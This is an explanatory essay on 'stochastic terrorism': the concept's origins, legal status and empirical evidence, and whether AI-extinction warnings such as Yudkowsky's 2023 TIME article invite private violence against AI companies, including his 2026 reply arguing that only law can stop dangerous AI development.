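# Stochastic Terrorism as a Charge Against AI-Risk Rhetoric

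## What does "stochastic terrorism" mean?

Stochastic terrorism is mass communication that raises the probability of ideological attacks by individuals whom nobody can identify in advance. Critics bring this charge, with or without using the term, against people who warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, would kill everyone. The critics argue that if millions of people are told that a few companies are about to end the human race, one of them will eventually attack somebody who works there.

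People who expect extinction argue, roughly, that engineers have no reliable way to give an AI system the goals they want. They also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to get rid of humans, and the ability. In their view, nobody could try again after such a failure.

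### From insurance to blame

The phrase "stochastic terrorism" originated in insurance. After September 11, 2001, American insurers needed to price terrorism risk, and Gordon Woo, an analyst at Risk Management Solutions, proposed a method. *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (Woo, 2002) compared the task to insuring against earthquakes. Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will hit California, but analysts can estimate the chance that a portfolio of Californian property will lose more than a given sum in a year. Statisticians use "stochastic" to describe processes like this, in which individual events happen by chance but follow a pattern over the long run.

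Woo sketched the simplest version under the heading "A stochastic terrorism model". It covers very large attacks, those that cause more than $1 billion of loss or 500 deaths. Security is either relaxed or strict. While it is relaxed, large attacks succeed at a rate U. After a success, border controls tighten, police watch suspects more closely, and in this simplified version no large attack succeeds until vigilance wears off, which happens at a rate V. The average wait for an attack is 1/U, and the average wait for security to lapse is 1/V. A full cycle therefore takes 1/U + 1/V on average and contains exactly one successful attack, so the long-run frequency of attacks, a figure insurers can use, is UV/(U+V). As a made-up example, if U is one attack a year and strict security lasts two years on average, a large attack succeeds about once every three years. If strict security lasts four years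 on average, one succeeds about once every five.

This model has no variable for speech. Elsewhere in the article, Woo remarked that public exhortations to jihad, on television or the internet, might move sympathisers with no long history in radical groups to act, and that such people would be hard to spot beforehand. This is close to the later idea, but Woo did not develop it. Woo's 2003 paper, *Insuring Against Al-Qaeda*, extended the approach to publicity cycles and copycat attacks, still with insurers in mind.

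The meaning most people now have in mind comes from a blog post. On January 8, 2011, a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, shot and wounded Representative Gabrielle Giffords. Within days, an author known only as G2geek posted on the political site Daily Kos about who had set off such shooters. In *Stochastic terrorism*, a critical survey of the concept, Angove (2024) treats this post as the turning point in the term's history. G2geek defined stochastic terrorism as "the use of mass communications to stir up random lone wolves" to commit violence that is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this usage, the stochastic terrorist is the person who broadcasts the message. G2geek drew parallels between Osama bin Laden and three Fox News hosts, Glenn Beck, Bill O'Reilly and Sean Hannity. The post's central image, which appears in *Stochastic terrorism*, an entry on the language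 blog Glossophilia, was a pot of water on the stove that anyone can predict will boil, though nobody can say where the first bubble will form.

The term's meaning changed between Woo's article and G2geek's post. Woo used "terrorists" for the attackers and was uncertain about when a known enemy would next succeed. G2geek was uncertain about who the attacker would be, and applied the label "terrorist" to someone who might never touch a weapon. Woo's formula has two rates that an analyst can try to estimate, while G2geek kept the word "statistically" but named no quantity to measure. The purpose also changed from pricing risk, which an insurer can do without blaming anyone, to assigning blame.

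The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij brought this second meaning into scholarship with their 2017 book *The Age of Lone Wolf Terrorism*. Their definition, which Angove quotes, is almost the same as G2geek's: "the use of mass media to provoke random acts of ideologically motivated violence". It ends with the same phrase about what is and is not predictable. They also reused some of the post's examples. One was Byron Williams, who set out in 2010 to commit mass murder at two organisations in San Francisco, the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Highway police stopped him after a shootout. Beck had verbally attacked the Tides Foundation 29 times in the preceding 18 months. Williams watched Beck's show avidly and called him a "primary source" for some of the beliefs behind the plan.

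### Originator, amplifier, receiver

Molly Amman, a former FBI profiler, and J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, give the fullest account of how the process is supposed to work. They published a first analysis in 2021 and have developed it since. Their *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (2025) describes a chain with three roles.

Stochastic terrorism begins with an originator, usually a charismatic public figure, though it can be an organisation with good communications. The originator wants some political or social result and presents it as good for society. To achieve this, they speak to a mass audience with hostility about a group or a person, and normally say nothing specific about violence.

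Amplifiers, such as news outlets and social media users, then repeat the message until the target comes to look degraded and less than human. Amman and Meloy emphasize the speed of this stage. They cite a study of Twitter in which users were 70 percent more likely to pass on false news stories than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

The receiver is a listener whom the originator has never met. Most listeners do nothing, but this one reacts to the message with anger, contempt or disgust, and at some point crosses a personal threshold and comes to see violence as justified and necessary to prevent a disaster. By then, the attacker may think of the attack as self-defence. Amman and Meloy add that receivers who go on to attack tend to see themselves as soldiers for a cause, and to believe that time is short and every other option has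 run out. Threat assessors call this belief "last resort" thinking, and it is one of the signs that have distinguished attackers from other people who worry the security services.

In the rhetoric itself the two authors look for a handful of features:

- The speaker presents the target as an existential threat, to the listener personally or to a group the listener belongs to.
- The speaker dehumanizes the target, above all with the language of disgust: vermin, disease, poison. Anger wants an obstacle out of the way, whereas disgust wants a contaminant eliminated.
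- There is urgency. Listeners must act now, before it is too late to act at all.
- References to violence come as hints or jokes. The speaker lets the audience draw the conclusion and, if there is an outcry, can cancel it by adding a few words of explanation.

None of these devices proves anything by itself. Amman and Meloy say that they also appear in benign speech by leaders, since any leader who wants people to act together has to persuade them that something is at stake. The list only partly fits AI-risk rhetoric, meaning public warnings that AI may cause extinction or something comparable. A warning of extinction describes an existential threat by definition and is usually urgent, but it doesn't require the speaker to call anyone vermin, and the danger it describes is primarily a machine.

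The standard illustration is the killing of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, in 1170. Becket had just excommunicated bishops who supported King Henry II. Henry furiously called his household drones and traitors for letting a low-born cleric treat their lord with contempt, and asked whether none of them would "deliver me from this turbulent priest". Four knights rode to Canterbury to arrest Becket and killed him when he refused to go with them. Amman and Meloy note that nobody has credibly shown that Henry ordered the killing and that his specific intent is unknown, but they conclude that his speech made the murder much more likely.

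That seems right, but the example is less typical than its fame suggests. Henry is clearly the originator and the knights are the receivers, but there is no amplifier, because the knights heard him directly. They also weren't random strangers. The crown fed and paid them, so they had good reason to treat a king's complaint as an instruction. The Williams case fits better because it has a broadcaster, a television network that carried the broadcasts for months, and a viewer with no connection to either.

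### What the speaker must have meant

Definitions of stochastic terrorism do not even agree on which part of the chain the term names. For G2geek and for Hamm and Spaaij it is the speaker's use of the media. Amman and Meloy define it as the act of violence that the rhetoric triggers, while treating the whole as a process. A more serious disagreement concerns the speaker's state of mind, and it leaves at least three definitions in circulation:

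- On the intent reading, a stochastic terrorist is someone who wants attacks to happen and uses mass communication to bring them about without giving an order.
- On the foresight reading, it is someone who knows, or plainly ought to know, that attacks are a likely result of speaking in a certain way, and who carries on regardless.
- On the probability reading, it is anyone whose public speech in fact makes such attacks more likely, whatever that person wanted or expected.

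G2geek's position was somewhere between the first two readings. G2geek argued that continuing the broadcasts took "something between callous disregard and deliberate intent", because the attacks predictably followed and the network understood this. Angove connects this with the terrorism scholar Richard Jackson's soft notion of intent, under which people who can be reasonably sure of an outcome count as having intended it. Amman and Meloy take the probability reading and write that the speaker's attitude may range from naivety to the full hope that someone will be killed. The definition at the head of this section also takes the probability reading, which is the widest of the three and the easiest for a speaker to meet without any fault.

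In another of Hamm and Spaaij's cases, the verdict depends on which reading is used. In 2012 Floyd Corkins, a gay rights activist, tried to commit mass murder at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation in Washington. He picked the target because the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, had listed it among anti-gay groups and placed its headquarters on a "Hate Map". On the probability reading, the center engaged in stochastic terrorism if the listing made the attack more likely. On the intent reading it did not, since nothing suggests that its staff wanted anyone shot. On the foresight reading, the answer depends on how likely an attack was and what the staff could have known. Angove points out that Hamm and Spaaij never say which standard they are using, and considers it a defect in a definition if it could class people who accurately describe a threat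 as indirect terrorists.

The same uncertainty applies to the charge against people who warn about AI. The claim that their words make attacks more likely is about cause and effect, and could be true of an honest and careful speaker, but calling them terrorists sounds like an accusation of intent. A critic who uses the phrase can give evidence that the warnings make attacks more likely and leave an audience believing that the speaker intends them.

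### Why the speech is usually legal

American law has no offence of stochastic terrorism. It has several neighbouring offences, and the speech in question usually falls outside all of them.

The nearest legal concept is incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance". The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only where the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Amman and Meloy (2024) compare this test with their own concept in *Incitement to Violence and Stochastic Terrorism*, and explain in the later chapter how the two differ. Unlike incitement, stochastic terrorism as they define it does not require intent. In their account, a stochastic process is complete only when somebody has attacked,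 whereas incitement can be complete even if nobody acts on it. Both involve likelihood, but to prove incitement a prosecutor must show that imminent lawless action was likely.

Most cases would fail the imminence requirement. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted about taking the street "later", because talk of breaking the law at some indefinite future time is not incitement. A television host whose viewer picks up a gun after 18 months of broadcasts is much further from incitement than that demonstrator was.

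Free speech protection also has an exception for true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat, but since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) prosecutors must show at least that the speaker recklessly disregarded the risk that the words would be taken as a threat. Someone who tells the public that a company is endangering the world has not said that anyone is going to hurt its staff, so this exception rarely applies either.

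A person who tells another to commit a murder can be guilty of solicitation, and people who agree to commit one can be guilty of conspiracy. Both offences require a link between the people involved that is absent from the stochastic model. Amman and Meloy write that people who do not know each other and are not working together cannot form a conspiracy, and that speakers and amplifiers will typically lack the guilty mind required for criminal liability for somebody else's violence. In most cases, only the attacker is liable for the attack.

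The categories can overlap. Amman and Meloy think the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 may have been both stochastic violence and incitement, since many listeners acted within hours of a speech. But they say that to find incitement, a court would have to read *Brandenburg* broadly enough to count a long series of earlier speeches as preparation for what the crowd did that day.

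## Does hostile public rhetoric make attacks more likely?

The charge of stochastic terrorism combines the claim that hostile rhetoric raises the overall rate of violence with the claim that a particular person's words caused a particular attack. Accusers often move from the first claim to the second, but evidence that rhetoric raises the rate doesn't establish that it caused a given attack. If a state raises its speed limit and road deaths go from 100 a year to 120, a statistician may be confident that the new limit kills about 20 people a year without knowing which of the 120 would otherwise have lived. Research on rhetoric can at best show a similar effect on the overall rate of violence, and many studies can't yet show that because they measure what people tell pollsters rather than what people do.

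### Experiments on attitudes

*Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) describes three experiments that Nathan Kalmoe, then a doctoral candidate in political science at the University of Michigan, ran before the 2010 American midterm elections. Participants read advertisements for House of Representatives candidates, some of which used mild violent metaphors, such as saying that a candidate would "fight" for something instead of working for it, or was in a "battle" instead of a race. They then answered questions about violence against political leaders. The first two experiments had 412 and 512 adults, and the third had 384 college students.

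The survey questions were much less mild than the advertisements. In Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015), Kalmoe lists some of the statements from the two national surveys. One was that the worst politicians should get a brick through the window, and another was that "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some of citizens' problems with government. Between 5 and 14 percent of respondents agreed with each violent option. People with the most aggressive personalities, such as those who say they might hit someone if sufficiently provoked, were 32 percentage points more likely to support violence than people with the least aggressive.

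The metaphors increased support for violence mainly among people who were already aggressive. In the published version, Kalmoe reports this pattern in all three experiments, with the strongest effect among young adults. In the second experiment, the metaphors had a significant effect only on aggressive young adults.

This roughly fits the stochastic model, in which most listeners are unmoved and a small, predisposed minority moves towards violence. But Kalmoe measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone became more likely to act. The advertisements also did not attack any person or group, so the experiments concern combative language in general and offer little evidence about hatred or warnings of danger.

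Survey answers about violence are also hard to interpret. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) argue in *American Support for Political Violence is Low* that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate survey estimates of public support for politically motivated violence, which run as high as 44 percent. This is a good reason to distrust Kalmoe's 5 to 14 percent as a measure of how many Americans would condone an attack. It affects the comparison between the two versions of the advertisements less, because readers were randomly assigned to a version and both groups should have about as many careless respondents.

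In a later study of voting, Kalmoe (2017) found that such metaphors mobilized strong partisans with aggressive personalities and put off those low in aggression. The net effect could be positive, negative or nil, depending on the audience. If something similar holds for violence, a speech could leave average opinion unchanged and still make the few listeners prone to violence more likely to act.

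### Studies that count violence

In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used records of actual crimes. American counties where many people use Twitter differ from other counties in many other ways, so a simple comparison would prove little. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked for differences in Twitter use that arose more or less by accident. Twitter gained many of its early users at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2007, which gave it a head start in the counties where some of them happened to live. If the festival affected later hate crime only by spreading Twitter, any extra hate crime in those counties is an effect of Twitter.

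Müller and Schwarz found that anti-Muslim hate crimes rose considerably more after the 2016 presidential primaries in counties where more people used Twitter. There was no such link before 2015. It appeared once Donald Trump's campaign had begun and anti-Muslim sentiment was rising on Twitter. Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted xenophobic tweets by his followers, mentions of Muslims on cable news, and hate crimes over the following days.

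This is good evidence that hostile messages on social media can lead to crime. It is weaker evidence about terrorism, since the FBI's hate crime statistics include vandalism and intimidation, which are far more common than attempts to kill. The comparison between counties also measures the effect of a whole platform at a particular moment, so it cannot isolate any one speaker's contribution.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the same economists' study of Germany, tests the mechanism more directly. It compared otherwise similar municipalities and found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more violent crimes against refugees in those where more people used social media. The effect shrank during internet outages, which cut people off from the posts but left the refugees, local resentments and political situation unchanged. Posts unrelated to refugees had no such effect, and the news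 cycle did not explain the pattern.

Cross-country evidence is broader and harder to interpret. In *Politician hate speech and domestic terrorism*, Piazza (2020) used data on between 135 and 163 countries from 2000 to 2017 and concluded that hate speech by politicians increases domestic terrorism by deepening political polarization. Piazza reports in *When politicians use hate speech, political violence increases* that countries whose politicians never or rarely used hate speech averaged 12.5 domestic terrorist incidents over the period, compared with 28.9 where politicians sometimes used it and 107.9 where they used it often or extremely often.

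Those averages don't isolate the effect of speech. The last group includes Iraq, Russia, Turkey and Sudan, all of which had wars or insurgencies in those years, and a civil war produces both hateful rhetoric from politicians and bombings. Attacks can also lead to hateful rhetoric, since politicians often turn on a minority after one. Statistical controls can account for some of this, but not all of it, because hate speech isn't randomly assigned to countries.

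In a 2025 article, *The Mathematics of Political Mayhem*, Andrea Molle, a political scientist at Chapman University, set out a computational model for predicting stochastic violence. It uses the kind of probabilistic modelling that Woo did for insurers, and Molle suggests that combining such models with policy measures could improve early warning. Researchers can use such a model to calculate what would follow if rhetoric had an effect of a certain size, but they still need data on attacks to estimate that size.

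Almost all the studies that count violence concern hatred of a group, such as Muslims, refugees or minorities in general. The nearest to an exception is *Fake news* (Piazza, 2022), a later study of more than 150 countries, which found that disinformation spread on social media drives domestic terrorism. But disinformation is false by definition, so the study does not cover people who sincerely warn about a danger. None of this research tests whether such warnings lead to violence. They might, since fear can also motivate violence, but the effect of anti-refugee posts is no guide to how large the effect of warnings about a technology would be.

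### How much one attack can show

The numbers in this example are invented. A speaker has an audience of one million people. Without the speaker, one person in every ten million would carry out an attack each year, so the base rate for this audience is an average of 0.1 attacks a year. The speaker's rhetoric either has no effect or triples the rate, to 0.3 attacks a year. Assuming attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, if the rhetoric has no effect, and 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent, if it triples the rate.

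Then someone in the audience carries out an attack. A year with an attack is about 2.7 times as likely if the rhetoric tripled the rate of attacks as if it had no effect. An observer who started with even odds on the two possibilities should now put the chance of tripling at about 73 percent, which is a substantial change but far from proof. Years without an attack are also evidence. Each is about 1.2 times as likely if the rhetoric has no effect as if it tripled the rate, so five of them would almost exactly cancel the evidence from the attack.

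The 73 percent is also only the probability that the rhetoric tripled the rate of attacks. If it did, two in three attacks happen because of the rhetoric, and the third would have happened anyway. The probability that the rhetoric caused this particular attack is two thirds of 73 percent, or about 49 percent. So the observer can be fairly confident that the speaker is dangerous but can't say that the speaker more likely than not caused the attack.

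Real attacks, at least deadly ones, are rarer than this. In *Politically Motivated Killers*, Nowrasteh (2026) counted 208 terrorists who killed at least one person on American soil from 1975 to 2025. That is about four a year in an average population of very roughly 280 million, or one per 70 million people a year. At that rate, an audience of one million would produce about one killer every 70 years, and tripling the rate would mean about one every 23 years. Including attacks that kill nobody would raise both rates, but few speakers have careers long enough for anyone to detect the difference between them.

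The observer in the example also picked out the speaker before the attack, whereas accusers usually start from the attack and look for a speaker. If a hundred speakers had separate audiences of a million each, and none of the speakers had any effect, members of those audiences would still carry out about ten attacks a year. After each attack, a journalist could look up the attacker's favourite broadcaster and find something alarming that the broadcaster had said.

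Alarming events can also drive both the rhetoric and the violence. A massacre, a war or a frightening invention gives speakers something to warn about, and it frightens people who follow the news but have never heard of the speakers. Warnings and attacks would then increase together even if the warnings had no effect. Publicity about a single event can also shift attitudes. *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which support for political violence rose after Mangione's arrest, which followed the killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The German internet outages helped to separate the effect of messages from the effect of events, but there is no such natural experiment for most speakers.

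Rhetoric may also change whom attackers target without changing how many attackers there are. Someone already set on violence may choose a target named in a broadcast. The people named are then in more danger, although the country as a whole is not.

Detailed case studies have not solved these problems. In *Van woorden naar daden* ("From words to deeds"), a RAND Europe study requested by the Dutch national coordinator for counterterrorism, Nederveen, Zürcher and colleagues (2024) examined three cases: the storming of the US Capitol in 2021, threats in 2022 against the Dutch minister Sigrid Kaag, and the 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. They judged it plausible that public discourse had played a part, but could not establish a causal link in any of the three.

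Some Capitol rioters cited Trump's words as their motive, but defendants have an interest in making themselves look less guilty. In the Halle case, there were signs that Björn Höcke, a politician of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, had influenced the attacker. But Höcke's language had little in common with what the attacker did, and the attacker's antisemitism was far more extreme than the party's rhetoric. The imageboards the attacker used were more directly linked to his radicalisation. Each case also had several speakers with overlapping messages, which social media users twisted as they passed them on, so it is hard to say who the agitator was.

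### Objections to the concept

Nederveen and colleagues recommend that people stop using the term "stochastic terrorism". They find both words problematic, but "terrorism" does more obvious harm, because calling somebody a terrorist can have serious consequences for that person and their community. One expert they interviewed objected that applying the word to speech goes against fifty years of terrorism research, which has centred on committing or attempting violence. Yet they concede that no existing alternative, such as "incitement", "dog-whistling" or "borderline content", covers the whole process from speaker through media to attacker. They considered "malicious provocation" and "indirect incitement" but found no exact replacement. "Indirect incitement" already has a meaning in Dutch criminal law, which requires that the speaker intend the crime or knowingly accept the risk of it.

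Angove also has doubts about the term "terrorism" and leans towards "stochastic violence". He proposes narrowing the concept to attacks that false or misleading demonisation of the target helped to inspire. This would exclude attacks inspired by scientists and journalists who report that certain companies threaten a habitable climate, or by whistle-blowers who expose war crimes. He compares two imaginary campaigns against factory owners, one that accurately describes how the owners exploit their workers and another that claims workers have been beheaded for minor offences and calls the bosses animals or a virus. Even if violence followed both, Angove would hold only the second responsible for inflaming it.

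An obvious objection to Angove's condition is that somebody has to decide what is false. Angove accepts that everyday politics is full of exaggeration and omission, but answers that his project is mainly theoretical and need not be easy to turn into policy. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but it is less helpful to anyone judging a forecast, whose truth may not be known for decades. The condition works better for claims about what people have done or what they are like.

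Other critics object to how people use the term. In *The "Stochastic Terrorism" Double Standard* (2023), the conservative writer Charles C. W. Cooke called it "the latest faux-academic ruse". He pointed to the plot to assassinate the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh and to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's claim that Republicans engage in stochastic terrorism, and argued that people apply the label hypocritically, according to party. His argument has some support. Nederveen and colleagues found fewer examples of left-wing violence labelled as stochastic terrorism, and they warn that people with power could use the concept to silence or discredit opponents. Still, partisan use is the fault of the users, and a critic can apply the concept consistently, as Hamm and Spaaij did to both Corkins and Williams.

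In *Don't Use These Free-Speech Arguments Ever Again* (2019), the Los Angeles litigator Ken White attacked the slogan that stochastic terrorism is not free speech, arguing that the First Amendment protects most "contemptible, bigoted speech". This is hard to dispute as a statement of American law, but other countries draw the line elsewhere. In June 2024 a Dutch court sentenced a politician to 200 hours of community service for interview remarks about the taboo on violence and the right to revolt, although nobody had shown that violence followed. Legal speech can still be harmful, and Nederveen and colleagues see some use for the concept of stochastic terrorism as a way to make speakers feel morally responsible for risks that no court would punish.

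### What threat assessors watch

People who work to prevent attacks spend less time on the speaker. They use tools such as the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), a list of 18 warning signs for judging whether an individual is moving towards violence. Amman and Meloy drew on it in their 2021 article, *Stochastic Terrorism and Incitement to Violence*.

Fixation, an intense preoccupation with a person or a cause, is by itself a poor guide to who will attack, because it is common among people who never do. Better signs come later, when the person researches a target, acquires what an attack would need, identifies with earlier attackers, sees themselves as a soldier, or believes that only violence is left. On this evidence, someone who talks constantly about a looming catastrophe is much less worrying than someone who has stopped arguing about it and started visiting a building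 at night.

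## Did Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article call for violence?

On March 29, 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems worldwide and indefinitely, and to be ready to use military force against a country that stayed out of the agreement and built them anyway. If "violence" includes government airstrikes, he did call for it. He did not call on private citizens to attack anyone, which is the kind of violence that the charge of stochastic terrorism is about.

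### What Yudkowsky proposed

The article responded to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to Business Insider, 1,125 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he declined to sign because the letter asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

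His alternative had no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

A ban of this kind achieves little if training moves to a country that hasn't joined. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The country with the datacenter might threaten to use nuclear weapons, so he added, in a passage on diplomacy, that the allies should make clear beforehand that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He also wanted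 diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

The country under attack would never have signed a treaty, so the airstrike is hard to describe as enforcing one. Two days later, Yudkowsky conceded on Twitter that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

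His institute still favours a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers compared several possible futures and judged that only one did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that future, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and agree to stop it. The futures they rejected include one in which states use sabotage and threats to hold back each other's AI projects.

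### How readers took it

Business Insider led with Yudkowsky's demand to "shut it all down", and the TIME article came up at a White House press briefing. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complained that some accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster, had quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters", phrases he never wrote. When he objected, they answered that he had pretty much said it.

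"Bombing" is a fair word for an airstrike, but the paraphrase leaves out who would do the bombing and when, so it could equally describe a man with a truck bomb. "Nuking" is wrong. Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he meant a conventional strike, carried out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article's wording supports this, since it calls for running a risk of nuclear war, not for starting one.

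The confusion had some basis, though. In an interview on the Bankless podcast earlier in 2023, Yudkowsky had wondered aloud how the world might reach a treaty under which the United States and China would "both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted the remark and noted that Yudkowsky had since retracted it on Twitter. Critics who cite it should mention the retraction.

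Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared Yudkowsky's worries. One reader, who was "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI, called the idea of bombing Chinese datacenters suicidal. The reader argued that it made sense only for someone more than 99 percent sure of doom, and that most experts put the figure below 20 percent. Another reader replied that even a 15 percent risk of extinction was reason to fear AI much more than nuclear war. Both were arguing about when states should risk a war, which has little to do with lone actors.

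Wil Perkins, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, raised the subject of lone actors, predicting that such messaging "will lead to terrorist actions against GPU clusters or individuals involved in AI". This is in substance the charge of stochastic terrorism, made years before the attacks that critics now cite. Perkins also misread the article as a call for "literal nuclear strikes", but the prediction rests on how intensely Yudkowsky's followers believe in the danger, not on that mistake. Somebody replied that left-wing rhetoric presumably makes rich people a little less safe too, and that this is a poor reason to silence the left. That is a sound objection to demanding silence, but it doesn't justify careless wording in a warning.

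Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, objected to the warnings themselves. In a Twitter exchange with Yudkowsky later in 2023, he accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering and frightening teenagers, and argued that law could keep intelligent machines in check as it does corporations. Yudkowsky replied that Facebook had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports a similar complaint from LeCun, who spoke of "apocalyptic cults", and the AI researcher François Chollet. They feared that people who see catastrophe as inevitable would become depressed and anxious instead of looking for solutions.

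### How well the concept fits

The article plainly presents the threat as existential and urgent, two of the features that Amman and Meloy look for in the rhetoric of stochastic terrorism. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this". He also quoted an email from his partner about her daughter losing her first tooth, and linked it to the fear that the girl would never grow up.

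The article lacks the other two features, dehumanization and veiled calls for force. Yudkowsky said that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had "gloated" about forcing Google to compete, and he called anyone who talks of arms races a fool, but he didn't compare anyone to vermin or disease. He described many AI researchers as people who fear a catastrophe and feel unable to stop it alone, and he wanted the rest of humanity to help them. He also said explicitly who should use force, against what, and in which circumstances, rather than leaving readers to infer it.

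He defended this bluntness as both honest and a deterrent. He took from George Orwell the idea that euphemisms let governments win support for brutal policies by hiding the harm involved, and said that critics were punishing him for stating that harm openly. He also argued that a country can only avoid an airstrike if it knows what would provoke one. A critic could answer that talk of airstrikes gets people, including private individuals, used to the idea of destroying datacenters. That may be so, but a reader who took the passage as support for private attacks would have to ignore most of it, which is about agreements between governments.

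The answer also depends on how a critic defines stochastic terrorism. If the term requires intent, the charge fails, because nothing in the article or the clarifications suggests that Yudkowsky wanted private attacks. The charge is harder to dismiss if foresight is enough. On March 30, 2023, he wrote that calling his proposal "violence" might "even encourage actual terrorism". He blamed his critics for this danger. The remark shows that he had considered that someone might act, but not that he had good reason to expect an attack. If the term requires only that rhetoric make violence more likely, the charge depends on the article's actual effect, which can't be determined from its text.

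### From extinction to violence

A critic can make a stronger case without mentioning airstrikes at all. It has five premises:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, almost everybody will die.
2. A few known companies are trying to build one and may soon succeed.
3. No government will stop them in time.
4. People may use force, even deadly force, to prevent the killing of innocents when nothing else will.
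5. Violence by private individuals would stop the companies, or slow them down enough to matter.

If all five are true, private violence seems to be justified. Yudkowsky argues for the first two and comes close to asserting the third. In his clarifications he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and added, "I expect that we all die." The fourth is a common view about defending other people, which many readers will have held before they heard of AI. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky therefore needs to add only the fifth. On this argument, warning of extinction invites violence even if the speaker condemns it.

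A desperate reader may not need to be confident about the fifth premise. In *Death and Desperation*, an undated post, a member of Yudkowsky's online community worries that someone who feels threatened and out of options might see an attack as the only hope, even if it would probably fail. This is close to the "last resort" thinking that threat assessors look for. The author is most concerned about lonely and depressed people who dream of becoming humanity's saviour.

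The charge of stochastic terrorism is about what people might do if they believed in the danger from AI, so it can't show that the danger is unreal. Yudkowsky ridiculed critics who seemed to assume that the laws of physics prevent any true proposition from being used to argue for violence. Some critics also suggest that people who warn of extinction but stay peaceful can't mean it. Yudkowsky answered that in 1945, many people thought the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. They worked on agreements to stop the spread rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because they understood that attacks would not have solved the problem.

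### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after the attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He first addresses the complaint that someone who supports airstrikes already supports violence. He argues that in a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources, under rules that ordinary people can learn. People know, for example, that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. He grants that laws can be unjust, but says people can usually avoid the violence behind them, whereas nobody can predict or avoid the violence of every stranger with a grievance. He wanted Altman, like everyone else, to face only lawful force, and to be able to avoid it by not building a superintelligence.

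The distinction is real, and it explains why a call for a law frightens people much less than a call for street violence. It fits a little less well when Yudkowsky applies it to a country that never signed the treaty. Such a country could foresee and avoid the airstrike, as his definition requires, but it would not have agreed to the rules or had a say in them. That makes an airstrike more like a threat between states than like police enforcing a tax law.

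He then rejects the fifth premise. He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California too. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its unused chips. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would replace him. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a comparable one a few months later. Blocking one coal-fired power station slightly reduces warming, but he argues that partial success doesn't help in the same way with AI. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 percent of humanity.

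Yudkowsky also does not think desperation changes this. He says a parent whose child has cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. He adds that attacks lose a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose support it needs for a treaty.

### Is "it would not work" a good enough reply?

Several commenters on the essay thought delay was valuable. One argued that closing Google's laboratory might, if Google were in the lead, give the world months more to pass laws or make AI safe. The commenter meant peaceful local efforts, but someone considering violence could reason the same way. Another pointed out that such a person would not recognise themselves in the story about puppies, because they see Altman as one of the causes of the disease. Yudkowsky can't easily call delay worthless, since in 2023 he had said a six-month pause was better than none.

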